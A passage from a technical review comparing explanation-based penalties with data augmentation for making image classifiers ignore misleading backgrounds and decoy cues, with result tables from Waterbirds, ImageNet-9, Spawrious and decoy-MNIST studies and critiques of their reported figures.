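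### Penalty and augmentation in one experiment

Chang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on the usual training set, where 95% of the birds have a matching background, and ran each method three times. They split the test images into two halves of 2,897, one where the background matches the bird and one, which they call the flip test, where it never does.

Their only explanation penalty was GradMask, a method related to RRR. They switched to it because the original RRR performed poorly. GradMask penalises the slope of the correct class's raw score instead of the summed log-probabilities. It also averages the squared slopes over the masked pixels, so the penalty doesn't grow just because the background fills most of the picture. They tried values of λ from 0.0001 to 1,000 and reported 10 as the best. They didn't test any Grad-CAM or relevance-based penalties.

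In the table, "background" labels networks trained on images with an altered background, and "bird removed" labels those trained on images without the bird. The third column averages the two halves. The last column gives the lead over the penalty on the flip test, with its uncertainty.

| Training method | Matching half | Flip test | All test images | Lead over the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
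| Ordinary training | 98.4 | 76.1 ± 0.4 | 87.3 | −1.5 ± 0.6 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 98.4 | 77.6 ± 0.9 | 88.0 | – |
| Background: noise | 98.4 | 80.7 ± 0.2 | 89.6 | +3.1 ± 0.5 |
| Background: shuffled pixels | 98.4 | 79.6 ± 0.5 | 89.0 | +2.0 ± 0.6 |
| Background: FGSM | 98.2 | 69.3 ± 1.5 | 83.8 | −8.3 ± 1.0 |
| Bird removed: painted scene | 95.2 | 85.6 ± 0.3 | 90.4 | +8.0 ± 0.5 |
| Bird removed: grey | 96.0 | 81.9 ± 4.9 | 89.0 | +4.3 ± 2.9 |
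| Bird removed: tiles | 96.1 | 81.6 ± 3.6 | 88.9 | +4.0 ± 2.1 |
| Bird removed: noise | 98.1 | 73.2 ± 1.2 | 85.7 | −4.4 ± 0.9 |
| Bird removed: shuffled pixels | 98.1 | 71.7 ± 0.6 | 84.9 | −5.9 ± 0.6 |
| Painted scene and background noise | 94.8 | 89.6 ± 0.7 | 92.2 | +12.0 ± 0.7 |

Noise backgrounds, shuffled backgrounds and painted scenes all beat the explanation penalty by more than three times the uncertainty. The penalty's gain over ordinary training is borderline. Label smoothing, which makes the training labels slightly less certain and does not target backgrounds, scored 78.7 ± 0.5.

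The choice of fill for the space left by the bird mattered more than the choice between penalty and augmentation. Among the networks trained on images without birds, scores ranged from 71.7% to 85.6%. Chang and colleagues conclude that removing the object works best when the fill looks natural. A network can detect a patch of noise and learn a separate rule for those images, while still using the background in all the others. A painted scene is harder to detect. But this can't be the whole explanation. A grey patch is as easy to detect as a noisy one, and grey scored almost nine points higher on average, though its results varied a lot between runs.

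FGSM probably failed for a different reason. It shifts each background pixel by a limited amount, so a lake may still look like a lake. Chang and colleagues report no Waterbirds result for cue swaps, which may be the most effective way to alter the background.

Flip-test accuracy also differs from worst-group accuracy. The flip test holds 2,255 landbirds on water but only 642 waterbirds on land, so a model that always answered "landbird" would score 77.8%, slightly more than the penalty's 77.6%. The penalty's score could come from classifying 80% of the landbirds and 69% of the waterbirds correctly, or 85% and 52%. A small shift towards answering "landbird" could produce a gain as small as the penalty's. Such a shift is a less likely explanation for the gain from the painted scenes, because the images without birds carry the opposite labels and so balance the two classes.

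### Better focus, lower accuracy

The penalty did change the networks' explanations as intended. Chang and colleagues measured how well each network's explanation picked out the bird, using DeepLiftShap, an explanation method that the penalty did not use during training. They ranked the pixels by importance and computed the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% if every bird pixel ranks above every background pixel.

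| Training method | Focus on the bird, flip test | Accuracy, flip test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 48.8 | 76.1 |
| Penalty, λ = 10 | 55.0 | 77.6 |
| Penalty, λ = 1,000 | 57.7 | 72.4 |
| Background: noise | 50.6 | 80.7 |
| Bird removed: painted scene | 48.4 | 85.6 |

The strongest penalty gave the best focus but the lowest accuracy of the five. Painted scenes raised accuracy by 9.5 points without changing focus. Across all the networks that Chang and colleagues trained on Waterbirds, focus accounted for only 8% of the variation in flip-test accuracy.

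One possible reason is that the sum of squared slopes is small when a cue is spread over many pixels. If the bird fills a fifth of a 224×224 image, the mask covers the remaining 40,000 or so background pixels. Suppose the network's score depends on the average colour of the background, with a total effect of w. Each pixel then has a slope of w/40,000, and the squared slopes add up to w²/40,000. A 4×4-pixel square with the same total effect would give w²/16, which is 2,500 times as much.

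Raising λ gives both sums more weight but does not change their ratio. A strong squared penalty would therefore mostly suppress slopes concentrated in a few pixels, including useful ones near the edge of the bird, before it much affected the diffuse background. This fits the poor result at λ = 1,000, but nobody has tested the explanation directly. A penalty on absolute slopes would not have this problem, because the absolute slopes add up to w in both cases.

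### Other photographs with misleading backgrounds

Chang and colleagues ran the same comparison on two more datasets. ImageNet-9 groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, with 5,045 training images in each. In its hardest test, every object appears on a background from the next class on the list. Caltech Camera Traps has photographs of wild animals from 20 locations in the American Southwest, and the test uses locations absent from the training data. Its classes differ greatly in size, so they reported AUC instead of accuracy.

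| Training method | ImageNet-9, next class's background (accuracy) | Camera traps, new locations (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.5 ± 0.6 | 70.2 ± 1.2 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 48.5 ± 1.4 | 72.2 ± 1.1 |
| Background: noise | 53.0 ± 2.5 | 70.9 ± 1.6 |
| Background: shuffled pixels | 53.3 ± 0.7 | 70.8 ± 1.9 |
| Background: FGSM | 47.9 ± 2.5 | 71.9 ± 1.8 |
| Object removed: painted scene | 50.0 ± 0.4 | 70.1 ± 2.1 |
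| Object removed: tiles | 45.9 ± 0.1 | 70.4 ± 2.8 |

On ImageNet-9, shuffling the background beat the penalty by 4.8 ± 0.9 points. On the camera traps, the penalty had the highest average of these methods, but none of the differences is large enough to be reliable. The camera-trap task is also less artificial because no experimenter paired animals with backgrounds, so the network may have depended less on the background to begin with.

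Shuffling also raised accuracy on the unaltered ImageNet-9 test images, from 82.0% to 83.5%. A network that ignored helpful backgrounds should have lost accuracy there, so part of the ImageNet-9 gain comes from something other than ignoring backgrounds. Chang and colleagues suggest that training on each object in more images helped the network recognise it.

Each network was tested on the same objects against both their original backgrounds and the next class's, which isolates the effect of the background. With ordinary training, changing the background raised the probability the network gave the next class by 10.1 percentage points. The rise was 9.9 points with the penalty, 9.2 with shuffled backgrounds and 7.4 with painted scenes. Shuffling gave the most accurate of the four networks, but painted scenes reduced reliance on the background more. The penalty hardly changed either accuracy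 or reliance on the background.

### A penalty with automatic masks

A penalty did better on Waterbirds in a study that did not compare it with augmentation. In *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) presented GALS, a method that gets its masks from CLIP. CLIP is a model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs to judge how well a caption fits an image.

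For each training image, GALS computes a Grad-CAM map of the regions that make CLIP match the image to "a photo of a bird" and another for "an image of a bird". It averages the two maps, scales the result to between 0 and 1, and subtracts it from 1. This gives a soft mask with high values in the regions that contributed little to the match. GALS then penalises the classifier's input gradients in proportion to the mask. It is therefore a form of RRR that generates its masks automatically and penalises absolute rather than squared gradients.

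Petryk and colleagues ran each method ten times with a pretrained ResNet-50 on two versions of Waterbirds. In the usual version, the background matches the bird in 95% of training images. In the other, it always matches, so no training image contradicts the background cue. The average gives equal weight to four groups, one for each combination of bird and background.

| Training method | 95% match, average | 95% match, worst group | 100% match, average | 100% match, worst group |
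|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.9 ± 0.5 | 73.1 ± 2.2 | 69.8 ± 2.0 | 34.3 ± 7.3 |
| Extra weight for the rarer class | 86.7 ± 0.5 | 73.7 ± 2.0 | 70.5 ± 2.0 | 34.8 ± 6.7 |
| Attention Branch Network | 86.0 ± 0.7 | 65.0 ± 2.8 | 72.2 ± 3.0 | 41.6 ± 6.8 |
| GALS | 89.1 ± 0.5 | 76.5 ± 2.4 | 79.7 ± 1.6 | 56.7 ± 3.9 |

The Attention Branch Network learns where to look without a mask. GALS beat ordinary training on worst-group accuracy by 3.5 ± 1.0 points when the background matched the bird type in 95% of training images, and by 22.4 ± 2.6 points when it matched in all of them. With ten runs, both leads are reliable. The study doesn't include RRR with human masks or any form of counterfactual augmentation, so it doesn't show how GALS compares with either.

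When bird type and background match perfectly in the training data, the labels fit "waterbird or landbird" and "water or land" equally well, so the data do not determine the task. Petryk and colleagues tested whether the mask could determine which task the network learned. They kept the training images, replaced the prompts with phrases such as "a photo of a landscape", and scored the network on recognising the background. GALS again beat ordinary training, by 2.2 points on average and 7.3 on the worst group.

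The ordinary network averaged 86.8% at classifying backgrounds in this experiment and 69.8% at classifying birds in the original one. These scores can't come from the same network. A network gets both tasks right or both wrong on a matching image, and exactly one right on a conflicting image, so the two averages can add up to at most 150%. These add up to about 157%. The experimenters probably used different validation labels to choose which stage of training to keep. If so, that choice alone moved the ordinary network towards the intended task, without a penalty or masks.

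### Boxes instead of outlines

A bounding box is much cheaper to draw than an outline, but it always includes some background. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, compared four penalties that use boxes around the object. These penalties differ in how they treat the background inside the box:

- The L1 penalty asks for an importance of 1 everywhere inside the box and 0 everywhere outside, so it rewards the network for using the strip of lake around the bird.
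- Per-pixel cross-entropy also asks for high importance throughout the box but puts no limit on the importance outside, so the network can go on using the rest of the lake.
- RRR\* penalises squared importance outside the box and leaves the inside alone. Unlike RRR, it works with any explanation that training can differentiate.
- The Energy penalty rewards a high share of the total positive importance inside the box. If the positive values add up to 10 and 6 of that lies inside, the score is 0.6, however those 6 units are distributed.

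Rao and colleagues recommend the Energy penalty, which they found kept the focus on the object even though the boxes contained background. But none of the four penalties stops a network from using the water visible in the corners of the box. A loose box around a digit would usually exclude a decoy square in the corner of the picture, but when the whole background is the cue, every loose box contains some of it.

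Most of their experiments use everyday photographs from PASCAL VOC and MS COCO, but they also tested a version of Waterbirds in which every bird's background matches its type in both the training and validation images. This is more realistic than the balanced validation sets in the other Waterbirds studies. They report that a few bounding boxes were enough to improve accuracy on images where the backgrounds no longer matched, and describe the effect as similar to that of guidance from language. They varied the penalty, the explanation, the layer and the architecture, but did not compare penalties with any other kind of repair.

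### What a coarse map can do with a large background

A Grad-CAM penalty is better suited to a large background than to a small patch. For a 224×224 image, the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 produces a map of 7×7 cells, each covering 32×32 pixels. A bird that occupies 100×100 pixels typically overlaps about 16 of the 49 cells. The other 33 contain only background, so a penalty can suppress them without affecting the cells over the bird.

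A small patch can't be separated this way because it shares its few cells with other parts of the picture, as the grey square does with strokes of the digit. The penalty therefore can't fully suppress the patch without affecting those parts too.

A large cue also produces a stronger signal in a Grad-CAM map than in an input gradient. Each pixel of a lake may have a tiny gradient, but the network's last layer can respond to "water" in all 33 cells. The penalty rescales the map to its maximum, so these cells can all have values close to 1.

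The coarse map still can't follow the bird's outline, and the cells along the bird's edge mix bird and background. A larger cue doesn't prevent spurious mapping either, because every cell in a ResNet-50 can depend on the whole image, including the lake.

In a small test, Petryk and colleagues replaced the input gradient in GALS with Grad-CAM and kept the masks the same. They trained on the images with a 95% match and scored the networks on the balanced validation images. The scores are averages over the two classes:

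| Source of the masks | Input-gradient penalty | Grad-CAM penalty |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP with a ResNet-50 | 87.3 | 84.4 |
| CLIP with a vision transformer | 88.3 | 87.2 |

The input gradient did better than the coarse map with both sets of masks, despite the coarse map's advantages. But the published scores have no error estimates, and a difference of 1.1 points could easily be due to chance.

GALS gets its masks from CLIP's 7×7 grid, enlarged to the size of the image. Masks this coarse can separate a bird from a forest, but they couldn't outline a grey square four pixels wide.

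### Penalising overlap with a background classifier

A more recent penalty needs no masks, only a label for the background of each training image. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, train two ResNet-50 networks side by side. One predicts the class and the other predicts the background. For every image, the program computes a Grad-CAM map from each network and adds a penalty when the two maps are similar:

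> total loss = class loss + λ₁ × background loss + λ₂ × similarity of the two maps

The background classifier shows where the background cue is, and the penalty is meant to make the class network rely on other parts of the image. To save computation, the program treats the weights of the Grad-CAM channels as constants and adjusts only the activations. An earlier version of the paper, *Regularization Using Contrastive Visual Explanation Pairs for Distribution Shifts* (2026), describes the entire map as a constant. The penalty would then have no effect on training, but the code printed in both versions holds only the channel weights constant.

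When the background is large, the class network could still rely on it while the penalty stays low. The background classifier can recognise water from part of the lake, and the penalty adjusts both networks, so the background classifier could use only the top of the picture while the class network uses the rest of the lake. One of the similarity measures, the negative mean absolute difference between the maps, would even encourage this, because it pushes the class network's map up wherever the background classifier's map is low.

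The hardest test for eX2L is Spawrious, a benchmark that Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues built from AI-generated pictures of dogs. The classes are breeds, and the cue is a background such as snow, jungle, desert or beach. During training, each breed appears mainly with one background in the one-to-one version and with two in the many-to-many version, for example corgis in snow and in forests. The test images show breeds and backgrounds in combinations absent from training. Each version has easy, medium and hard settings, which use different backgrounds and are ranked by how badly an ordinary classifier does on them.

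On the hard many-to-many setting, eX2L averaged 82.24 ± 3.87%, with 66.31 ± 8.73% on the worst combination of breed and background. That is the best of five versions of the method, which differ in how they measure similarity. All results come from three runs:

| Training method | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.4 ± 2.4 | 54.9 ± 2.5 |
| Group DRO | 77.7 ± 2.2 | 54.4 ± 1.4 |
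| DANN | 76.8 ± 4.8 | 55.4 ± 9.3 |
| eX2L, mean absolute difference | 82.2 ± 3.9 | 66.3 ± 8.7 |
| eX2L, cosine similarity | 81.4 ± 7.5 | 64.3 ± 13.3 |
| eX2L, soft Dice | 76.1 ± 4.5 | 54.1 ± 7.8 |
| eX2L, structural similarity | 74.2 ± 6.6 | 46.1 ± 11.9 |
| eX2L, Jensen-Shannon distance | 60.8 ± 24.1 | 38.0 ± 36.1 |

DANN trains a network so that its internal features do not reveal which set of training conditions an image came from. On the worst group, the best version of eX2L scored 11.4 ± 5.2 points higher than ordinary training and 10.9 ± 7.4 points higher than DANN. Neither lead is reliable with three runs, and choosing the best of five versions makes a lucky result more likely. Of the other four versions, only the one with cosine similarity scored higher than ordinary training on the worst group.

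eX2L's lead over group DRO on the worst group shrank from 11.9 points with the ResNet-50 to 2.8 with ConvNeXt-Base, a larger and more modern architecture. With ConvNeXt-Base, eX2L led ordinary training on that group by 16.0 points. Medina and colleagues interpret the ConvNeXt results as evidence that eX2L benefits more than other methods from a better network, but its smaller lead over group DRO is evidence against that.

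On Waterbirds, most of eX2L's advantage over ordinary training seems to come from sampling. Medina and colleagues trained eX2L on equal numbers of images from each group but trained the ordinary network on the skewed data. In their preliminary tests, the version with the mean absolute difference scored 53.4% on the worst validation group when trained on skewed data and 85.7% when trained on equal groups. In the final tests, it scored 87.5 ± 0.6%, compared with 86.0 ± 1.2% for group DRO, which also trained on equal groups, and 23.7 ± 21.1% for ordinary training. Sampling is less likely to explain the Spawrious result, because group DRO also trained on equal groups there and did no better than ordinary training.

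Medina and colleagues left out augmentation so they could compare eX2L with other methods that change the loss. Their results therefore don't show whether a penalty or augmentation works better on Spawrious.

### Why the scores do not add up to a ranking

Waterbirds scores from different papers are not comparable, even for ordinary training. With a ResNet-50 and a 95% match between bird type and background, Sagawa and colleagues reported 60.0% accuracy on the worst group, Sadiku and colleagues 65.0%, and Petryk and colleagues 73.1%. This 13-point range is larger than the gain from GALS on the same data. Medina and colleagues' figure is much lower, at 23.7%, because they changed the group proportions.

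A rough conversion suggests that the penalty in Chang and colleagues' experiment was weak. If Petryk and colleagues' networks also classified 98.4% of the matching images correctly, and waterbirds on land were the worst group, their averages would imply about 77% on the flip test for ordinary training and 81% for GALS. That gain of nearly five points is about what Chang and colleagues got from noise backgrounds, and three times what they got from their penalty. The two penalties differ in their masks, whether they square the slopes, and their training settings, and no experiment has varied these one at a time.

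## How do the results change as the confounder gets stronger?

Some repairs remain much more effective than others as the cue gets stronger. When a colour block fills half of the image, CDEP and region noise help little or not at all, while RRR and the more thorough forms of augmentation still raise accuracy from 15% to around 70%. When the cue matches the label more often, accuracy falls less with augmentation using generated images than with a penalty on the network's internal features. No study has compared RRR with region replacement or a cue swap while varying the strength of a single cue, so these results come from different methods on different datasets.

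### Match rate, size and ease of learning

The match rate is the share of training images in which the cue agrees with the label. Some papers give a correlation instead. With two equally common classes and two equally common cue values, the correlation is twice the match rate minus one. The last column below gives the lowest average loss that a network could reach by using only the cue:

| Match rate | Correlation | Exceptions in 1,000 images | Lowest loss from the cue alone |
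|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 500 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 200 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 50 | 0.20 |
| 98% | 0.96 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Going from 95% to 100% confounding removes the last images on which relying on the cue increases the network's loss. In the Waterbirds experiment by Petryk and colleagues, this step widened the penalty's worst-group lead over ordinary training from 3.5 to 22.4 points.

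A few training images that break the correlation may not help much, because a network can memorise them. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained a ResNet-18 from scratch to tell whether a small red square was bright or dark. The confounder was the brightness of the background, which matched the label in 98% of the 800 training images. The network classified all 16 exceptions correctly in training, but on new images its accuracy in the worst group was 1.8%.

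The cue fills about 2% of the image in the original decoy MNIST and 50% in the version by Heo and colleagues. No study has increased the cue's size in steps.

Ease of learning is harder to measure because it depends on the network and on how difficult the real evidence is. The decoy digits and clothes come closest to isolating it. Both use squares of the same size and match rate, but the squares lowered the score of Friedrich and colleagues' network by 20 points on the digits and 31 on the clothes, which are harder to recognise.

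### A cue that fills half the image

In their 2023 experiments, Heo and colleagues trained a fully connected network on digits beside a colour block. The block always matched the label in training and always contradicted it at test. The table gives averages over three runs with standard deviations:

| Training method | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst digit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.1 ± 1.3 | 10.5 ± 5.4 |
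| Group DRO | 64.1 ± 0.1 | 28.1 ± 0.1 |
| RRR | 72.5 ± 1.7 | 46.2 ± 1.1 |
| CDEP | 14.5 ± 1.8 | 10.0 ± 0.7 |
| Integrated-gradients penalty | 26.7 ± 1.3 | 17.6 ± 1.2 |
| Region noise (Avg-Ex) | 29.5 ± 0.3 | 19.5 ± 1.4 |
| PGD-Ex | 67.6 ± 1.6 | 51.4 ± 0.3 |
| IBP-Ex | 68.1 ± 2.2 | 47.6 ± 2.0 |

CDEP did no better than ordinary training here, although it reached 97% with the corner square. Friedrich and colleagues found that CDEP kept most of its gain on the corner square even when the mask was in the wrong place. The penalty may therefore have a general side effect that can counter a small cue but not a large one.

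RRR has the highest average, 4.9 ± 1.3 points above PGD-Ex, but PGD-Ex leads by 5.2 ± 0.7 points on the worst digit. The printed figures therefore show no overall winner between the best penalty and the best augmentation.

A small vision transformer, a network that relates image patches to one another through attention, also did poorly with the same cue, averaging 10.0% under ordinary training. A penalty on its attention maps raised this to 19.0%, and PGD-Ex raised it to 64.6 ± 4.7%. PGD-Ex does not depend on an explanation method, which may be why its score is so similar on the two architectures.

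The drop from the corner-square results should not all be attributed to the size of the cue, because Heo and colleagues also changed the network, the shading of the test cues, and the augmentation method. Friedrich and colleagues had used a convolutional network, given the test squares random shades, and augmented the data by overwriting the square completely.

A rough calculation can adjust for the different test sets by assuming that a network classifies some images by the cue alone and the rest by the digit, with 96% accuracy on the latter. A cue-only answer is right one time in ten when the shade is random and never when the block contradicts the label. On these assumptions, networks given ordinary training relied on the cue for about 48% of the images in the 2017 experiment by Ross and colleagues, which also used a fully connected network, and for about 84% in the half-image experiment.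 With RRR, the shares were about 0% and 24%. Reliance on the larger cue seems harder to remove, although the networks and the cue's colours also differed.

### Two different scores for RRR

RRR's average of 72.5% is uncertain because another table in the same paper gives lower figures. In that table, which shows how the results depend on the settings, the scores for RRR are:

| Penalty weight λ | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst digit |
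|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39.2 ± 2.2 | 21.5 ± 0.6 |
| 10 | 64.1 ± 0.1 | 28.1 ± 0.1 |
| 20 | 49.1 ± 2.7 | 33.2 ± 4.3 |
| 100 | 50.1 ± 0.4 | 35.2 ± 2.3 |
| 500 | 48.0 ± 0.9 | 36.2 ± 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 49.6 ± 1.7 | 30.5 ± 6.1 |

The best average is 64.1%, and all four numbers in its row are identical to those for group DRO in the main results. The published conference version has the same mismatch.

The rows for RRR and group DRO have the same averages and the same standard deviations, so one of them is probably a copying error. Heo and colleagues also tried λ = 1, which the second table omits, and tuned RRR's weight decay, a setting that keeps the network's weights small. These choices could explain the gap between 64.1% and 72.5% without an error, but they don't explain why the two rows match.

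If RRR's true score is 64.1%, it is below both PGD-Ex and IBP-Ex on average and about 20 points below them on the worst digit. The score for PGD-Ex is also uncertain, because its main result uses a maximum pixel change of κ = 3, but κ = 2 averaged 74.6 ± 5.6%, higher than either figure for RRR. RRR and PGD-Ex both help a great deal when the cue is large, but the data don't establish which is better.

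RRR also seems harder to tune when the cue is large. Halving λ from 10 to 5 lowered its average by 25 points, and doubling it to 20 lowered it by 15. On the corner square, Ross and colleagues found that a λ ten times too large or too small made little difference.

### Why a penalty on slopes weakens

RRR makes the network's response flat at the training images, but the response can still change between them. Heo and colleagues illustrate this with a three-layer network that separates points in a plane, where the vertical coordinate is the cue. The ideal boundary is a vertical line. With RRR and no weight decay, the boundary was nearly vertical at every training point but curved between points. Strong weight decay straightened it. IBP-Ex produced nearly vertical boundaries without weight decay.

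Their first theorem makes the same point for a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose smoothness depends on length scales. A feature's length scale is roughly how far the feature must move before the output changes much. The model has a relevant feature x₁ and a cue x₂, and the slope along the cue is zero at every training point. If the cue then shifts by δ, the theorem states that

> f(x₁, x₂ + δ) − f(x₁, x₂) ≥ (2δα/β) × Θ(x₁²x₂⁶ + δx₁²x₂⁵)

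Here α/β is the average of 1/(length scale)², and Θ means "of the order of". The change is small only if α/β is small, which requires long length scales and so a very smooth function. Both features share the same α and β, so this smoothness also limits how sharply the function can respond to the relevant feature.

The inequality can't hold for every set of labels, because reversing the sign of all the labels would reverse the sign of the left side, but the right side would stay positive when x₂ is positive. It is safer to read the theorem as an argument about how the remaining sensitivity depends on smoothness. Each feature could in principle have its own length scale, but Heo and colleagues point out that neural networks have no separate smoothness setting for each input.

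Their appendix adds a result for a small ReLU network with one hidden layer. If all the cue's slopes are zero at a training image, a change to the cue can still alter the output by an amount of the order of

> (squared size of all the weights) × (length of the change to the cue)

The length is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. If all 16 pixels in a small square change by 25 grey levels, the length is 100. If all 392 pixels in a larger block change by the same amount, it is about 495. With the same weights, the effect that RRR doesn't control can therefore be almost five times as large for the block. Smaller weights would offset this, but they would also weaken the response to the digit.

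Measurements on the half-image decoy fit this explanation. Heo and colleagues computed the median size of the gradient on the block, and the median ratio of that gradient to the one on the digit:

| Training method | Gradient on the block | Ratio of block to digit |
|---|---|---|
| RRR | 0.0023 | 0.26 |
| IBP-Ex | 6.7 | 0.05 |

RRR almost eliminated the slopes on the block, but it also shrank the slopes on the digit, so the block's were still about a quarter as large as the digit's. IBP-Ex had much larger slopes everywhere, but the block's were only a twentieth as large as the digit's. A low value of RRR's own penalty can therefore be misleading when the rest of the explanation has shrunk too.

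Smoothness matters less for augmentation. The second theorem by Heo and colleagues limits the effect of a cue change to

> |f(x₁, x₂ + δ) − f(x₁, x₂)| ≤ 2C × (α/β) × δmax × fmax

where δmax is the largest possible change to the cue, fmax is the largest output, and C is the coverage, which measures the gaps that training leaves in the range of cue values. Smoothness still helps, but augmentation can also lower the limit by reducing C. If the loss is small for every possible cue value, C is zero however sharply the function responds to the relevant feature.

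The theorem applies to a cue that is a single number. A cue with many independent pixels is harder to cover with altered copies. Even if each pixel could take only two values, a 16-pixel square would have 65,536 possible patterns and a 392-pixel block about 10¹¹⁸. A uniform colour block needs far fewer copies, but only if they change the colour of the whole block together instead of adding separate noise to each pixel.

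### Why noise fails on a large cue but replacement need not

The linear regression example by Heo and colleagues shows why region noise becomes less effective as the cue grows. Each of its D cue features equals the number to be predicted, y, plus added noise with variance 1. Averaging them gives an estimate of y with a noise variance of only 1/D, while the relevant feature's noise variance stays at 1/K. The best prediction weights each source by the inverse of its noise variance, so the relevant feature gets a weight of

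> K / (K + D)

With K = 10, this is 0.5 for ten cue features and 0.09 for a hundred. Once D exceeds K, the noisy cue predicts y more accurately than the real evidence does, so training favors a model that relies on the cue.

Stronger noise helps only if it grows with the cue. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the relevant feature's weight becomes K / (K + D/σ²). With 392 cue features and K = 10, σ would have to be about 6.3 for the relevant feature to get half of the weight. The highest σ that Heo and colleagues tried on images was 2, which would give the relevant feature a weight of 0.09 in this example.

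Region replacement is different because the new values are unrelated to y, so averaging them doesn't help predict y. If the training set contained only copies with replaced regions, the best linear model would ignore the cue, whatever its size.

In practice, the originals usually stay in the training set, and there the cue still equals y. The next table extends the linear example to that case. It assumes one copy of each original, K = 10, and a mean of 0 and variance of 1 for both y and the replacement values. Each entry is the relevant feature's share of the total weight:

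| Cue features | Noise, copies only | Noise, with originals | Replacement, copies only | Replacement, with originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 83% | 100% | 94% |
| 10 | 50% | 33% | 100% | 86% |
| 100 | 9% | 5% | 100% | 84% |
| 392 | 2% | 1% | 100% | 83% |

As the cue gets stronger, the relevant feature loses almost all of its weight with region noise, but its share never falls below 83% with replacement. This is because depending on the cue increases the model's loss on every replacement copy.

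The share declines slightly under replacement because independent random pixels average to nearly zero, so a model that relies on their average makes little extra error on the copies. Filling the whole region with one random value would keep the share at 94% for any size. This is a reason to give the colour block a random new colour rather than fill it with speckle.

Unlike a linear model, a neural network could still learn a separate rule for speckled regions. But Heo and colleagues did not test region replacement on the half-image decoy, so region noise's score of 29.5% is not evidence against region replacement. A simple way to test whether augmentation can handle a cue this large would be to give each block a random colour.

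### Cues that match the label more often

RRR with masks can work at a match rate of 100%, as it does on both versions of decoy MNIST. The studies that vary the match rate use other methods, with RR-ClArC as the penalty. RR-ClArC is related to RRR but needs a label for whether each image contains the cue instead of masks. It compares the network's internal activations on images of one class with and without the cue to find the direction that represents the cue. It then adds the squared slope of the output along that direction to the loss.

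RR-ClArC has a weakness at high match rates. If only eight of a class's 400 training images are exceptions, one side of the comparison has just eight images. At a 100% match rate, one side is empty in both classes, so RR-ClArC can't compute the direction.

The augmentation in these studies is counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which generates its own exceptions. For example, suppose a network has to recognise smiling faces, and a watermark is usually opaque on the smiling ones and transparent on the others:

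1. CFKD takes an unsmiling face with a transparent watermark and uses an image generator to look for a small, realistic change that makes the network answer "smiling".
2. If the network relies on the watermark, the search is likely to make the watermark opaque and leave the mouth alone.
3. A teacher, which may be a person or another network, compares the two images and decides that the face is still not smiling.
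4. CFKD adds the altered image to the training set with the label "not smiling" and retrains the network.

The result resembles a cue swap, but nobody has to draw a mask or identify the cue in advance. If the network already relies on the mouth, the search changes the mouth, the teacher also labels the class as changed, and CFKD discards the image. A network that relies more on the cue should therefore produce more corrective images. This may explain why the method works even when the original data have no exceptions.

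*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* has the widest comparison across match rates, varying the correlation from 0 to 1 on the red squares and the smiling faces, with 1,000 images each. As the correlation rose, CFKD's accuracy stayed very stable on the squares and fairly stable on the faces. Accuracy fell sharply for ordinary training, RR-ClArC and deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each group, and only CFKD could run at a correlation of 1.

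Delzer and Bender compare two distributions of the cue. In the first, the cue matches the label in 98% of images of both classes. In the second, one class contains both cue values equally often and the other has the same value in 98% of its images, so a guess from the cue alone would be right 74% of the time at best. This is similar to the skin lesions, where patches appear on half of the benign images and none of the malignant ones. Each cell gives the average accuracy over the four combinations of class and cue, followed by the accuracy on the worst one:

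| Dataset and best accuracy from the cue alone | Ordinary training | Group DRO | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red squares, 98% | 51.1 / 1.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Red squares, 74% | 68.1 / 12.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, 98% | 51.3 / 7.3 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling, 74% | 59.4 / 1.0 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
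| Blond hair, 98% | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond hair, 74% | 76.2 / 40.6 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Tissue, 98% | 55.3 / 9.2 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Tissue, 74% | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |

In the blond-hair task, the cue is the person's sex. The tissue task is to detect breast cancer in microscope images, and the cue is the images' colour cast, which depends on the hospital that made them.

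Across the four datasets, CFKD leads RR-ClArC in average accuracy by a mean of 7.0 points with the stronger cue and 3.5 points with the weaker one. This agrees with the sweep, but the individual differences range from −2.6 to 14.9 points. Each method does better on the worst group in four of the eight comparisons, so CFKD's advantage is much clearer in average accuracy than in the groups the cue harms most.

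By Delzer and Bender's figures, CFKD gained an average of 25 points with the stronger cue and 15 with the weaker one, and RR-ClArC gained 18 and 12. Delzer and Bender nevertheless describe the improvements as largely consistent between the two distributions. A stronger cue lowers accuracy more, so a correction method has more to recover and can gain more while still ending with a lower score.

Chance could explain many of these differences, because each row starts from a single trained network. The validation sets are also tiny. With the stronger cue, each rare group has only two validation images, so one of those images changes the average group accuracy by 12.5 points. RR-ClArC's settings depended on that average, while CFKD used the share of generated changes that the teacher accepted, which doesn't require group labels.

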